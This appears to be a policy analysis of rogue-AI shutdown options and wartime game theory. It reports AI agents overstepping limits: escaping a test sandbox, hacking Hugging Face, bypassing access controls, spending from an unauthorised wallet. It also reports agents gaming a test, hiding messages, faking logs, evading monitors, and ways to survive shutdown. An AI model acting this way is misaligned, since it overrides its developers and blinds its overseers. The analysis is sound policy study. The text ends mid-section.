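# Would a State at War Shut Down Its Own Computing and Networks to Stop a Rogue AI?

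## The scenario and what a shutdown could achieve

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control, in ways its developers and users did not intend. If such a system copied itself onto machines in many places, a government might be able to stop it only by switching those machines off or cutting their network connections or electricity. This would harm any modern country, but it would harm a country at war more, because its armed forces depend on much the same machines, networks and power, and its enemy might keep its own systems running.

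Suppose that two states are at war and that an AI is running outside human control on machines in both. It is taking over more accounts and computers, and nobody knows how many copies exist. Officials in one or both states consider switching systems off. If only one state does so (a lone shutdown), it keeps fighting with fewer systems while the enemy still has all of its own. If both do so at about the same time (a joint shutdown), both lose capability. No government has faced this decision, so predictions have to draw on similar cases. The first question is what a shutdown would accomplish.

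A shutdown here means that a government deliberately switches off compute, networks or power on its own territory. Compute means the chips and data centres that run AI and other software. Switching off a data centre stops everything running inside it, which may include hospital record systems and military maps as well as the AI, and it requires either the operator's help or someone who can force entry. Cutting a network leaves the AI running on the machines it already occupies but makes it harder for it to copy itself further or pass messages between copies. Cutting power also stops the machines, unless they have another source of electricity, and it cuts off everything else on the same power line.

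Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, uses "rogue AI" for the system responsible for a loss of control. Another RAND paper, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), describes loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An AI that faithfully serves a hostile government fits neither definition. The difference matters in a war because an enemy may be able to call off its own cyberweapon, while a rogue AI has no owner who could do so. Operators in a failing control room, however, might not be able to tell the two apart for quite a while.

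### How far real incidents had gone by December 2026

By December 2026, AI systems had repeatedly slipped past the limits their developers set, but the incidents were small enough that companies, not governments, dealt with them. One of the best documented cases came in July 2026, during internal security tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mostly looking for answers to the test OpenAI had set them. They left notes for one another on an internal service, divided up the work, and took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

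On 5 July OpenAI's security team opened an incident after the agents' traffic brought down the internal service. The team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' notes, but the people in charge did not yet understand what the notes were for. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave messages. The break-in at Hugging Face was under way by 11 July. A security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs. A day later they connected what they had found with Hugging Face, and the company then quarantined the main model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

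Some experts reject the word "rogue" for this. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Woodward has a fair point about motive, since the agents were cheating on a test and weren't hostile to anyone. But a definition based on control and intention does not require rebellion, and the agents did things that no one at OpenAI wanted, in places no one there was watching.

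There were other such lapses. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

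No state in these incidents had to choose between stopping an AI and keeping its own networks running. In the Hugging Face incident, the developer could still stop its models, and did. The delay is more worrying, because it occurred at a company examining its own systems in peacetime.

### Stopping one system in one country

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether government officials in the United States could shut down a rogue AI if the company could not or would not. The paper, written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, which studies the politics of energy, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the AI's electricity quickly. It arranges the possible responses in six steps, each to be taken only if the earlier ones fail.

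| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the firm that deploys the system | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; cancelling passwords and access tokens | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
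| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost control of its own systems; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Forced disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Officials must reach many private firms, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses compute abroad |

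Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. Cancelling a password can affect only one AI, whereas cutting grid power to a shared data centre targets every customer in the building.

The first two rungs already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues see signs from testing that agents may be able to get round monitoring, and they note that agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that half of 40 simulated attacks got past one monitoring system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in all ten trials. The system caught only eight of the 40 in every trial. The company designed these attacks to probe its own defences, so the results don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed, but they do show that a government relying on a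 developer to raise the alarm could wait a long time for a warning.

A government might reach the sixth rung by any of four routes. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may fail to agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that all four occurring together should not be treated as bad luck, as it would be in an ordinary accident, because a capable AI could produce the whole combination by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise give the order. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and war makes agreement harder still, because a government whose power stations and hospitals are under attack will naturally suspect the enemy first.

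The Brown paper uses a deliberately modest example of an AI that somebody has to shut down. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the adapted agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials that nobody has listed. It extracts payments labelled as consulting fees. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent sends it false logs, and the developer of the original model has no control over the adapted version.

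Cutting a data centre's grid connection may not stop its machines. Data centres keep backup power on site for such interruptions, and Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which it kept facilities running after they had lost the grid. Running on backup power is also a recognised practice in the industry. Hale reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026) that the department wanted East Coast data centres on their own generators during a heatwave in July 2026 so that households could run their air conditioning. A utility that disconnects a site may therefore achieve nothing until the fuel runs out. To stop the machines sooner, someone has to enter the site and turn off the generators too, which puts the government back on the fourth rung, dealing with the operator or sending people in.

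Disconnecting data centres suddenly can also disrupt the power grid. In 2026 data centres shed 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds from PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, roughly the output of three big nuclear reactors. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects that rules will soon require such sites to stay connected during a grid disturbance. A government that cut off many data centres at once would be deliberately causing the kind of event those rules are meant to prevent, so its engineers would want to stage the cuts, which would take time.

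The law could also delay a shutdown. US grid rules make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site quickly, or for software in one building that endangers people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the process could last long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere. During a war or an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission lines. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes the department's use of this power for a Michigan plant that regulators had judged unnecessary. Lawyers would have to interpret the power quite broadly for it to cover disconnecting a customer.

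Congress could write a clearer legal authority for a shutdown. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals generally concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry the decision out. A clear line of authority would shorten the argument in Washington, but someone would still have to shut off the generators.

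The Brown paper covers only US domestic authority and sets aside civilisational emergencies, in which it says officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles. A government fighting a major war might well treat a court order as a formality too. The paper's central finding, legal delay, is therefore the one that applies least well to a state at war.

The physical difficulties carry over much better. Officials still have to deal with backup power and find the machines. Because running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, the possible sites are numerous, small and hard to see. The sixth rung can also fail because the AI uses compute abroad, including, in wartime, the enemy's data centres, where the first state has no authority.

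Even for peacetime, Colgan and colleagues claim only that cutting the power is useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They accept that it will probably fail if an AI can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

### Stopping a system that has spread around the world

Vermeer begins with that harder case, assuming an AI that has spread across the globe, or soon will, and that threatens both human welfare and the survival of the US government. He leaves aside local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and examines three options that the United States might conceivably attempt alone and at short notice: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground, and releasing other AI programs against the rogue one. The study is preliminary.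 Vermeer reasons from published engineering work about measures that nobody has tried for this purpose, so the study is more useful for identifying the conditions for success than for forecasting.

An internet shutdown would be meant to keep the AI from copying itself and to stop existing copies from working together. Vermeer expects it to slow both activities without reliably ending either. The internet has few central points whose loss would bring down the whole network, and a capable AI might find routes that people do not ordinarily use. Even a perfect shutdown would only contain the AI. Every copy would remain on its machine, and people would have to find and remove the copies by other means.

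They would also have to organise that search without the internet, which a government's responders use to find out what is happening and to tell each other what to do. For any government, this is the most awkward feature of a shutdown. Factories, banks, emergency services, traffic systems and armed forces also depend on the internet, and a long shutdown without preparation would do massive economic harm and endanger lives.

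Vermeer doubts that a shutdown would work without timely agreement from several other countries, because much of the equipment that carries global traffic is outside the United States and privately owned. Physically disconnecting the network, the most thorough option, would need almost unanimous agreement. In a world war, or even a regional one, some of the governments whose agreement was needed would be enemies. A state might try to isolate only its own part of the internet, which Vermeer thinks the United States could perhaps do. This could stop new copies of the AI from crossing the border over the internet, but it would not affect copies already inside the country.

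A shutdown meant to stop the AI could also take away the means to fight it, most of all what Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, programs that would track the rogue system from machine to machine and delete it. He rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other measures, though he called them highly speculative in 2025. Their main advantage would be computing power, since the defenders could give their programs whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to rely on whatever machines it could break into. A government that had already shut its data centres would have lost this advantage. In the sequence Vermeer sketches, the hunter/killer programs would go first, and a network shutdown would follow to limit the spread of whatever survived.

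A hunter would first need to be able to break into unfamiliar systems and establish itself there. Vermeer assumed that this would be practical in any world that already had a rogue AI with the same skill, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident have since done it. His actual worry was that a program free enough to beat a rogue AI might be too free for its makers to control. The incident is relevant here too, because OpenAI's agents were skilled at breaking into computers but the company had trouble keeping them where it put them.

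A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power systems over a wide area. Using one would hardly count as a shutdown, since the effects would extend beyond the borders of the state that used it. Vermeer finds the effect on computers highly uncertain, partly because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and the large computing facilities that would be the main targets may weaken it more than most buildings do. Power lines could suffer more damage than servers, so the attack might severely harm the population while leaving much of the AI working.

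Using nuclear warheads against a rogue AI would look to other governments exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Vermeer makes this judgement without assuming a war. He thinks even partner countries might retaliate with nuclear weapons unless the United States had talked to them and found a credible way to signal its purpose. If two nuclear powers were already at war, an enemy would be very unlikely to believe that the warheads were meant for an AI.

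One of Vermeer's conditions for using the pulse is that it must do more damage to the AI's ability to reach its goals than to people's ability to survive and respond. The same condition applies to switching off a network or a power grid. An AI with backups, or with machines that keep running through the blackout, could be disrupted less than hospitals. Vermeer advises planning and coordinating before a crisis, so that measures too slow to negotiate from scratch could be ready. Players in crisis exercises have also wished for a shutdown plan. States that expect to fight each other need such a plan most, though they also have the least opportunity to write one together.

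### The bargain for a state at war

A shutdown works best early, against one system on machines that officials can identify. Only one site has to shut down, and most of the country does not notice. A shutdown works worst against an AI that has already spread, and it is also most disruptive then because the government has to switch off much more. Late detection puts a state in this second situation. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. OpenAI took about eight days to raise the alarm over a break-in by its own models.

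A shutdown would weaken the state militarily relative to its enemy and harm its own economy and population. Officials may misjudge the size of either harm, but they can be sure that both would begin within minutes of the order. They can't be as sure of the benefit, which depends on finding the right sites, stopping the generators as well as the grid supply, and leaving no useful path open. It also depends on what happens when the systems come back on. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt a service without understanding what the agents had been doing there, and the agents resumed within days.

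A shutdown that only slows a rogue AI can still be worthwhile. A week's delay might give engineers time to find most of the copies, and could justify a large military loss if the alternative is catastrophe. How large the benefit must be to outweigh that loss is a question for formal models. But however thorough its shutdown, a state acting alone leaves copies running in enemy territory, and these can return when its networks reopen. If they do, the state will have taken the full military loss for a benefit that lasted only as long as the shutdown.

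## Theory: when the gain from shutting down exceeds the military loss

A government thinking about a shutdown has to weigh a certain harm against an uncertain benefit, and a small model makes the comparison easier to follow. Let p be the probability, as officials see it, that the threat from the AI is real. Let L be the loss their country would suffer if the AI did its worst, and let d be the amount by which a shutdown lowers the chance of that loss. On the other side are the military cost, meaning the fighting power the state loses relative to its enemy, and the civil cost, meaning the harm to its own economy and population. Shutting down is worthwhile when

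p × d × L > military cost + civil cost.

Suppose officials put p at 0.3, L at 1,000 and d at 0.05. The benefit is then 15, so they should shut down only if the two losses from shutting down total less than 15. The units are arbitrary but must be the same throughout, so someone must decide how many lost battles would be as bad as a catastrophe.

Much of what follows depends on pL, the expected loss if nobody acts. In the model, doubling the probability p that a state assigns to the threat affects its behavior in the same way as doubling the loss L that it expects from the threat. Both numbers are the state's beliefs, and an enemy's warning could raise or lower p.

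### Why a lone shutdown achieves so little

Protection from a rogue AI is what economists call a public good, because both states benefit from it no matter who provides it. People are usually tempted to let others provide public goods, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced an exception in 1983, the weakest-link public good. Brooks retells his example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The inhabitants of a low-lying island each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so a landowner who builds higher than the neighbours wastes the extra work.

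An AI with copies in two warring countries poses much the same problem. If only one country shuts down, the copies on the enemy's machines survive, so d is small. It isn't quite zero, because the AI loses some of its machines and perhaps some time.

Other dangers from AI work differently. In a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed to build advanced AI. A 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%, and a pause by one country alone lowers it almost as much, to 29%. Those figures apply if the danger ends for both countries once the first has come through it, so that the leader's caution protects everyone. Once a rogue AI has spread, one country's caution would not be enough.

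Hirshleifer's island gives some reason for hope. In a textbook version that Brooks reproduces, two neighbours each give up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both do. A neighbour who contributes alone loses 1, and the other gains nothing by holding back, because the dyke protects no one unless both contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the idea on people who took turns to move, and their results strongly confirmed that free-riding is lowest for goods of this kind.

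War gives less reason for that hope. On the island, a neighbour who builds nothing gets nothing, but an enemy that keeps its systems running while the other side shuts down gains a military advantage. It may value that advantage more than protection from the AI.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates of the harm or benefit of a real shutdown. Each row shows how much better or worse off one state is than if both states kept their computing and networks running.

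| What happens | Fall in the chance of loss (d) | Military effect | Civil cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states shut down | 0.40 | −10 | 10 | 0.40pL − 20 |
| This state shuts down alone | 0.05 | −30 | 10 | 0.05pL − 40 |
| Only the enemy shuts down | 0.05 | +30 | 0 | 0.05pL + 30 |
| Neither shuts down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The military loss of 10 in a joint shutdown represents the fear among officials on each side that the enemy has left some of its systems running or will recover faster. It doesn't measure an actual change in relative strength, because two states can't both become weaker relative to each other.

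Below a pL of 50, even a joint shutdown costs more than it is worth, and both states stay on.

When pL is between 50 and about 143, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both would be better off cooperating but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If the enemy stays on, a state that shuts down loses 40 and achieves almost nothing. If the enemy shuts down, a state that stays on gains 30 and avoids losing 20. This combined advantage of 50 exceeds the extra protection from shutting down too, 0.35pL, until pL reaches about 143.

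From there up to 800, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each state wants to shut down if the other does and to stay on if the other does not. With p at 0.3 and L at 1,000, pL is 300 and the payoffs are as follows, with this state's result first.

| | Enemy shuts down | Enemy stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **This state shuts down** | 100, 100 | −25, 45 |
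| **This state stays on** | 45, −25 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable here, meaning neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone. Both can shut down and gain 100 each, or both can stay on and gain nothing.

Above 800, the small protection from a lone shutdown outweighs the military loss of 40, and each state shuts down whatever the other does. If L is 1,000, the three thresholds are reached when p is 5%, about 14% and 80%. A government that thought the threat 15% likely would shut down if it knew the enemy was doing the same, but it would shut down alone only if it thought the threat more than 80% likely.

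In the stag hunt, a state also needs some confidence that its enemy will shut down, though greater fear of the AI can make up for a lack of trust. At a pL of 200, the state should shut down if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the enemy will too. That threshold falls to 31% at a pL of 300 and 11% at 500.

The states might also act in turn. If one shuts down first and the enemy can see it, the enemy's best reply in the stag hunt is to follow, which gives it 100 instead of 45. But this works only if the enemy is just as worried about the rogue AI. If its own experts put pL at 100, the enemy is in the prisoner's dilemma range, and it will stay on and press its attack.

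Researchers disagree about which of these games describes the race to build advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that it is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it is a trust dilemma (or stag hunt), because the dangers are so great that each state would prefer to hold back if its rival did. In the shutdown model, either game could apply, depending on how large officials believe pL is.

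*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a halt to work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. It calculates how great the harm from losing control must be for a state to pause if its rival does (the "cooperation threshold") and for it to pause even if its rival races on (the "unilateral break threshold"). These correspond to the 143 and the 800 here. The paper finds that between the two thresholds, the result depends on diplomatic trust and on how well states signal their intentions.

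*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows that, for AI that designs its own successors, the game depends on both the size of the risk and how the risks from the two players combine. In this model, each player gains 1 by starting such a project, and the project does expected damage r to both. When the damage from two projects adds up, an r of 0.75 produces a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1.5 neither player wants to start. When two projects do no more damage than one, an r of 1.5 produces a stag hunt. Conitzer compares the players in this case to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well enjoy some too, since more candles won't change whether the house burns down.

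A rogue AI with copies in both countries resembles the flammable house. If risks added up instead, a lone shutdown would do half as much good as a joint one, so d would be 0.20. With the other numbers unchanged, each state would then shut down whatever the other did once pL passed 250, and the states in the payoff table would no longer need to trust each other. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a lone shutdown can achieve, which is an engineering question.

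Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up lighting candles, since not lighting them is the natural default, and suggests that habit explains it. States at war face the opposite default because their machines are already running. To reach the better outcome, both governments must do something drastic at about the same time.

### When defeat looks as bad as catastrophe

The example assumes that a catastrophe is far worse than any military setback, but leaders do not always think so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race could, for the same reason, accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

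Suppose a government rates defeat at 1,000, the same as catastrophe. A military loss of 30 then equals a rise of only three percentage points in the chance of losing the war. If shutting down alone raised that chance by ten points and gave the enemy an equal advantage, the military loss would be 100. The game would then become a stag hunt only at a pL of about 343, and the two states in the payoff table would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a government certain that the threat was real would shut down alone only if this raised its chance of defeat by less than four points. Assuming a worse catastrophe would do little to favor a shutdown, because a leader who considers defeat just as bad would rate it as worse too.

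A state with nuclear weapons may have less to fear from defeat. James Fearon argues in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is very hard to invade, however weak its other forces. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its warheads protect it. A nuclear power that shut down might lose battles or outlying territory but would probably keep its capital. If this protection halved the military stake in the example from 30 to 15, a state would shut down alone at a pL of 500 instead of 800.

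This protection works only if the warheads remain usable during the shutdown. Fearon expects that states can keep their nuclear command systems on by isolating them from outside networks. But while nuclear weapons reduce the military loss from a shutdown, they also add a danger, because a state losing on the battlefield can raise the risk of nuclear war to make its enemy stop.

How much a state values winning matters as well as how much it fears losing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates when states would keep an agreement to limit AI. If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and the chance of catastrophe without coordination is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as a state that broke it would have less than a 74% chance of winning. The figure of 1.5 assumes that states care little about gains beyond what they already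 hold, but states fighting over territory plainly do care about such gains. If victory is worth twice as much as the agreement, the same calculation gives a limit of about 56%.

### Leaders who are losing

A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse a public that knows much less about a foreign conflict than its leader does. Since the public can't tell whether a decision was sensible, it judges the leader by how the conflict turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also encourages leaders to prolong wars that are going badly. A leader who will lose office if the war ends now fights on in the hope of a recovery, even where a well-informed public would stop.

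Such a leader sees a lone shutdown as giving up the last chance. The leader also gives less weight to the AI catastrophe, because someone who expects to lose office anyway has less left to lose. Suppose the leader counts the catastrophe as a loss of 200, although the country's loss would be 1,000. With p at 0.3, the leader's pL is 60. The country is in a stag hunt and would gain from a joint shutdown that it could trust, but its leader is in a prisoner's dilemma and will keep its computing and networks running whatever the enemy does.

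Any leader, whether winning or losing the war, faces a further problem if the public judges by results. If a shutdown works, people see the blackouts and the lost ground but not the catastrophe it prevented, so they may punish the leader for a decision they should have wanted.

Desperate states have taken enormous risks before. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation leading to a disastrous war. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but added to the risk of a setback at the end. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and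 also when they were behind.

The evidence about falling behind is rather weak. The researchers looked for this effect only after their planned tests had found nothing, and it was statistically significant in one version of their analysis but not in another. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a rogue AI could hurt both states. In one of the planned tests, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. In the shutdown model, however, a high enough risk makes every state shut down. If leaders behave like these participants and respond more to the enemy's last move than to the size of the danger, better evidence about the AI will change their decisions less than the model predicts.

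A leader facing defeat could, however, welcome a joint shutdown, because it might halt an enemy offensive that depends on drones and satellite data. The shutdown would help the losing side if the enemy's army needs its computers more than the losing army does.

### Unequal dependence on compute

In this example, one state's forces depend heavily on compute and its enemy's depend on it very little. If the first state shuts down alone, it loses 50 in military terms and its enemy gains 50. If the second shuts down alone, the shift is only 10. A joint shutdown therefore moves the balance by 40 in favour of the less dependent state. The civil loss is still 10 each, the values of d are unchanged, and the fear of cheating is left out.

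The more dependent state will join a shutdown only if its pL is above about 171, and will act alone only if it is above 1,200, which is impossible if L is 1,000. The less dependent state will join above about 57 and act alone above 400. If both put pL at 500, the less dependent state will shut down whatever its enemy does, and the enemy, seeing this, does best to follow. The difference in dependence then solves the problem of trust, because one side is willing to go first.

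It also creates a reason for suspicion. The less dependent state comes out 30 ahead from a joint shutdown even when pL is zero, so it would want one even if it did not believe in the threat, and its enemy can work this out.

Roussel and colleagues find a different pattern in the race to superintelligence. A country that is well ahead may pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the one behind races on because it sees a chance to catch up. In the shutdown example, the technologically advanced state is the one that refuses to shut down. Its lead in the race gives it room to slow down, but it would lose its technological advantage on the battlefield if it turned off its computers.

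### Partial shutdowns

A government might try to avoid much of the military loss by switching off only civilian systems, or by disconnecting its networks at the border. Whether this is better than a full shutdown depends on the ratio of military loss to d. A full shutdown by one state alone has a military loss of 40 and a d of 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if pL exceeds 800. A partial shutdown with a military loss of 10 and a d of 0.02 would be worthwhile if pL exceeded 500. But if the AI had also reached the military computers left running, d might fall almost to zero, because the AI could keep operating from them.

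Brooks raises a similar possibility for Hirshleifer's island. A worried landowner could build a dyke around the whole property, including the side that faces the neighbour. On a square island split between two owners, this takes 50% more dyke than protecting the coast alone, and the owner stays dry whatever the neighbour does. A state that could cut itself off in this way would no longer depend on its enemy's choice.

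The comparison fails because the AI is already on the state's own machines. The state would have to clear them first and then keep its networks isolated for as long as copies survived abroad, which could be far longer than a shutdown would last. Isolation also wouldn't prevent harm that doesn't arrive through a network.

If both states agreed to switch off only civilian systems, each would want to check what the other had left running. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that military and civilian uses of AI are nearly impossible to tell apart from outside, and that inspections close enough to separate them could reveal military weaknesses. A full shutdown would hurt both states much more, but it should be easier to check, because any data centre still running would break the agreement.

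### Waiting for better evidence

The model so far assumes that officials decide once, with whatever evidence they have. In practice they can wait for more evidence, and they will want to. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, working out who was responsible was a key need in shaping the international response. Waiting lets a state avoid shutting down over a false alarm, but it gives the AI time to spread, which lowers d.

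With p at 0.3 and L at 1,000, the joint shutdown is worth 100 to each state if they act at once. If waiting would reveal for certain whether the threat was real, and the AI did not spread in the meantime, waiting would be worth 114, because the states would avoid a pointless shutdown seven times out of ten. The advantage of 14 disappears once d has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.35, which takes about 30 hours if the AI spreads fast enough to halve d every week. At that rate, waiting eight days, roughly the time OpenAI needed to notice the break-in by its own agents, would be worth only 48.

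A state considering a lone shutdown has more reason to wait for evidence but less time to do so. At a p of 0.3, it would lose 25 by acting alone. If it immediately became certain of the threat, it would gain 10 by acting alone, but at the same rate of spread this gain would disappear in a little over two days, after which even perfect evidence would not justify a lone shutdown.

Officials could also shut down the machines first and then investigate. If the alarm turned out to be false, they could restore everything within days, and the harm to civilian life might be modest. Military losses are harder to reverse when only one side has shut down, because the enemy is unlikely to give back ground it took in the meantime.

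## Theory: why an enemy's request to shut down is hard to believe

A state that wants its enemy's systems down could falsely report that a rogue AI is spreading through both countries' machines, propose a joint shutdown, and then leave its own machines running. A state that had really found such an AI would send much the same message, so the receiving government couldn't rely much on the wording to tell whether the warning was real.

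A deceptive sender gains a military advantage if the receiver shuts down, whether or not the rogue AI exists, and an honest sender doesn't want to shut down alone. Both therefore want the receiver to comply.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the term for messages that senders lose nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that nobody can check. Such messages can still be useful. In one example, a company wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if she is able and an easy one if she is not. Sally wants whichever job suits her, so she tells the truth and the company can believe her. In a second version, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. She would claim to be able in either case, so the company learns nothing from the claim. A wartime request to shut down is hard to believe for the same reason, since an enemy would want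 the state to shut down whether or not there was a rogue AI.

A speaker who has only a small incentive to exaggerate can still convey rough information. An enemy should therefore be easier to believe when it asks for less. If it asks for only two named commercial data centres to be shut down, it gains little by lying. But such a small shutdown would also do little to stop an AI that had already spread.

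### What a promise to shut down is worth

The request will usually include a promise that the sender will shut down too. In the worked example, the sender has no reason to keep that promise in the prisoner's dilemma range, where pL is between 50 and about 143, but it does have a reason in the stag hunt range. Farrell and Rabin call a promise of the second kind self-committing, because a sender that expects to be believed does best by keeping it.

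The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this is not enough. In his example, as Farrell and Rabin retell it, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who has decided to hunt rabbits still wants the other to hunt stag, because 8 is better than 7. Both hunters will therefore promise to hunt stag whatever they intend, so the promise reveals nothing. Likewise, a state that has decided to keep its systems running still gains if its enemy shuts down, so it will promise to shut down as readily as an honest state would.

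Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. In each pair, one player could send the other a written note saying which move the sender intended to make.

| Version of the game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promisers who did cooperate | Receivers who cooperated after a promise | Pairs in which both cooperated |
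|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no notes | – | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, sender writes and then chooses | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, sender chooses and then writes | 82% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, sender writes and then chooses | 79% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

Aumann's prediction failed badly when senders wrote their messages before choosing. It did much better when they chose first, as Farrell had expected. In that case, cooperation followed a promise every time in one group of six players and only 7% of the time in another.

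A government at war should probably assume that the enemy's generals made their plans before its diplomats wrote the message, as in the version of the experiment with the 38% result. The students also had no quarrel with one another and were playing for about ten dollars. However, if a state's officials fear the AI enough, they can act on a promise that would be far too weak for a hunter in Aumann's game. The hunter needs to be 88% sure that the other will hunt the stag too before it is worth chasing, whereas a state with a pL of 300 needs to be only 31% sure that its enemy will shut down.

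Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, offer a more theoretical reply to Aumann. In their model, two governments decide whether to arm. Nearly all governments would rather not arm if the other holds back, but a few would arm regardless. The most nervous of the others arm for fear of meeting one of these aggressors, the slightly less nervous arm for fear of the nervous, and the fear can spread until everybody arms. Talk can stop this. Moderately wary governments badly want to know what the other side will do, so they send a hostile message, which settles the question. The peaceful governments send friendly messages. They know that any friendly reply comes either from a government like themselves or from one of the rare aggressors, and they can accept that risk.

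The result depends on aggressors being rare, and Baliga and Sjöström say it does not apply to starting a war when striking first gives a large advantage. A state already at war can hardly assume that its enemy is unlikely to be an aggressor, and the enemy would gain a large advantage if the state shut down. As an example of friendly talk that went wrong, they cite a 1935 accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of Britain's. Britain accepted Hitler's signature, but he had no intention of respecting the accord.

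### True warnings that sound like bluff

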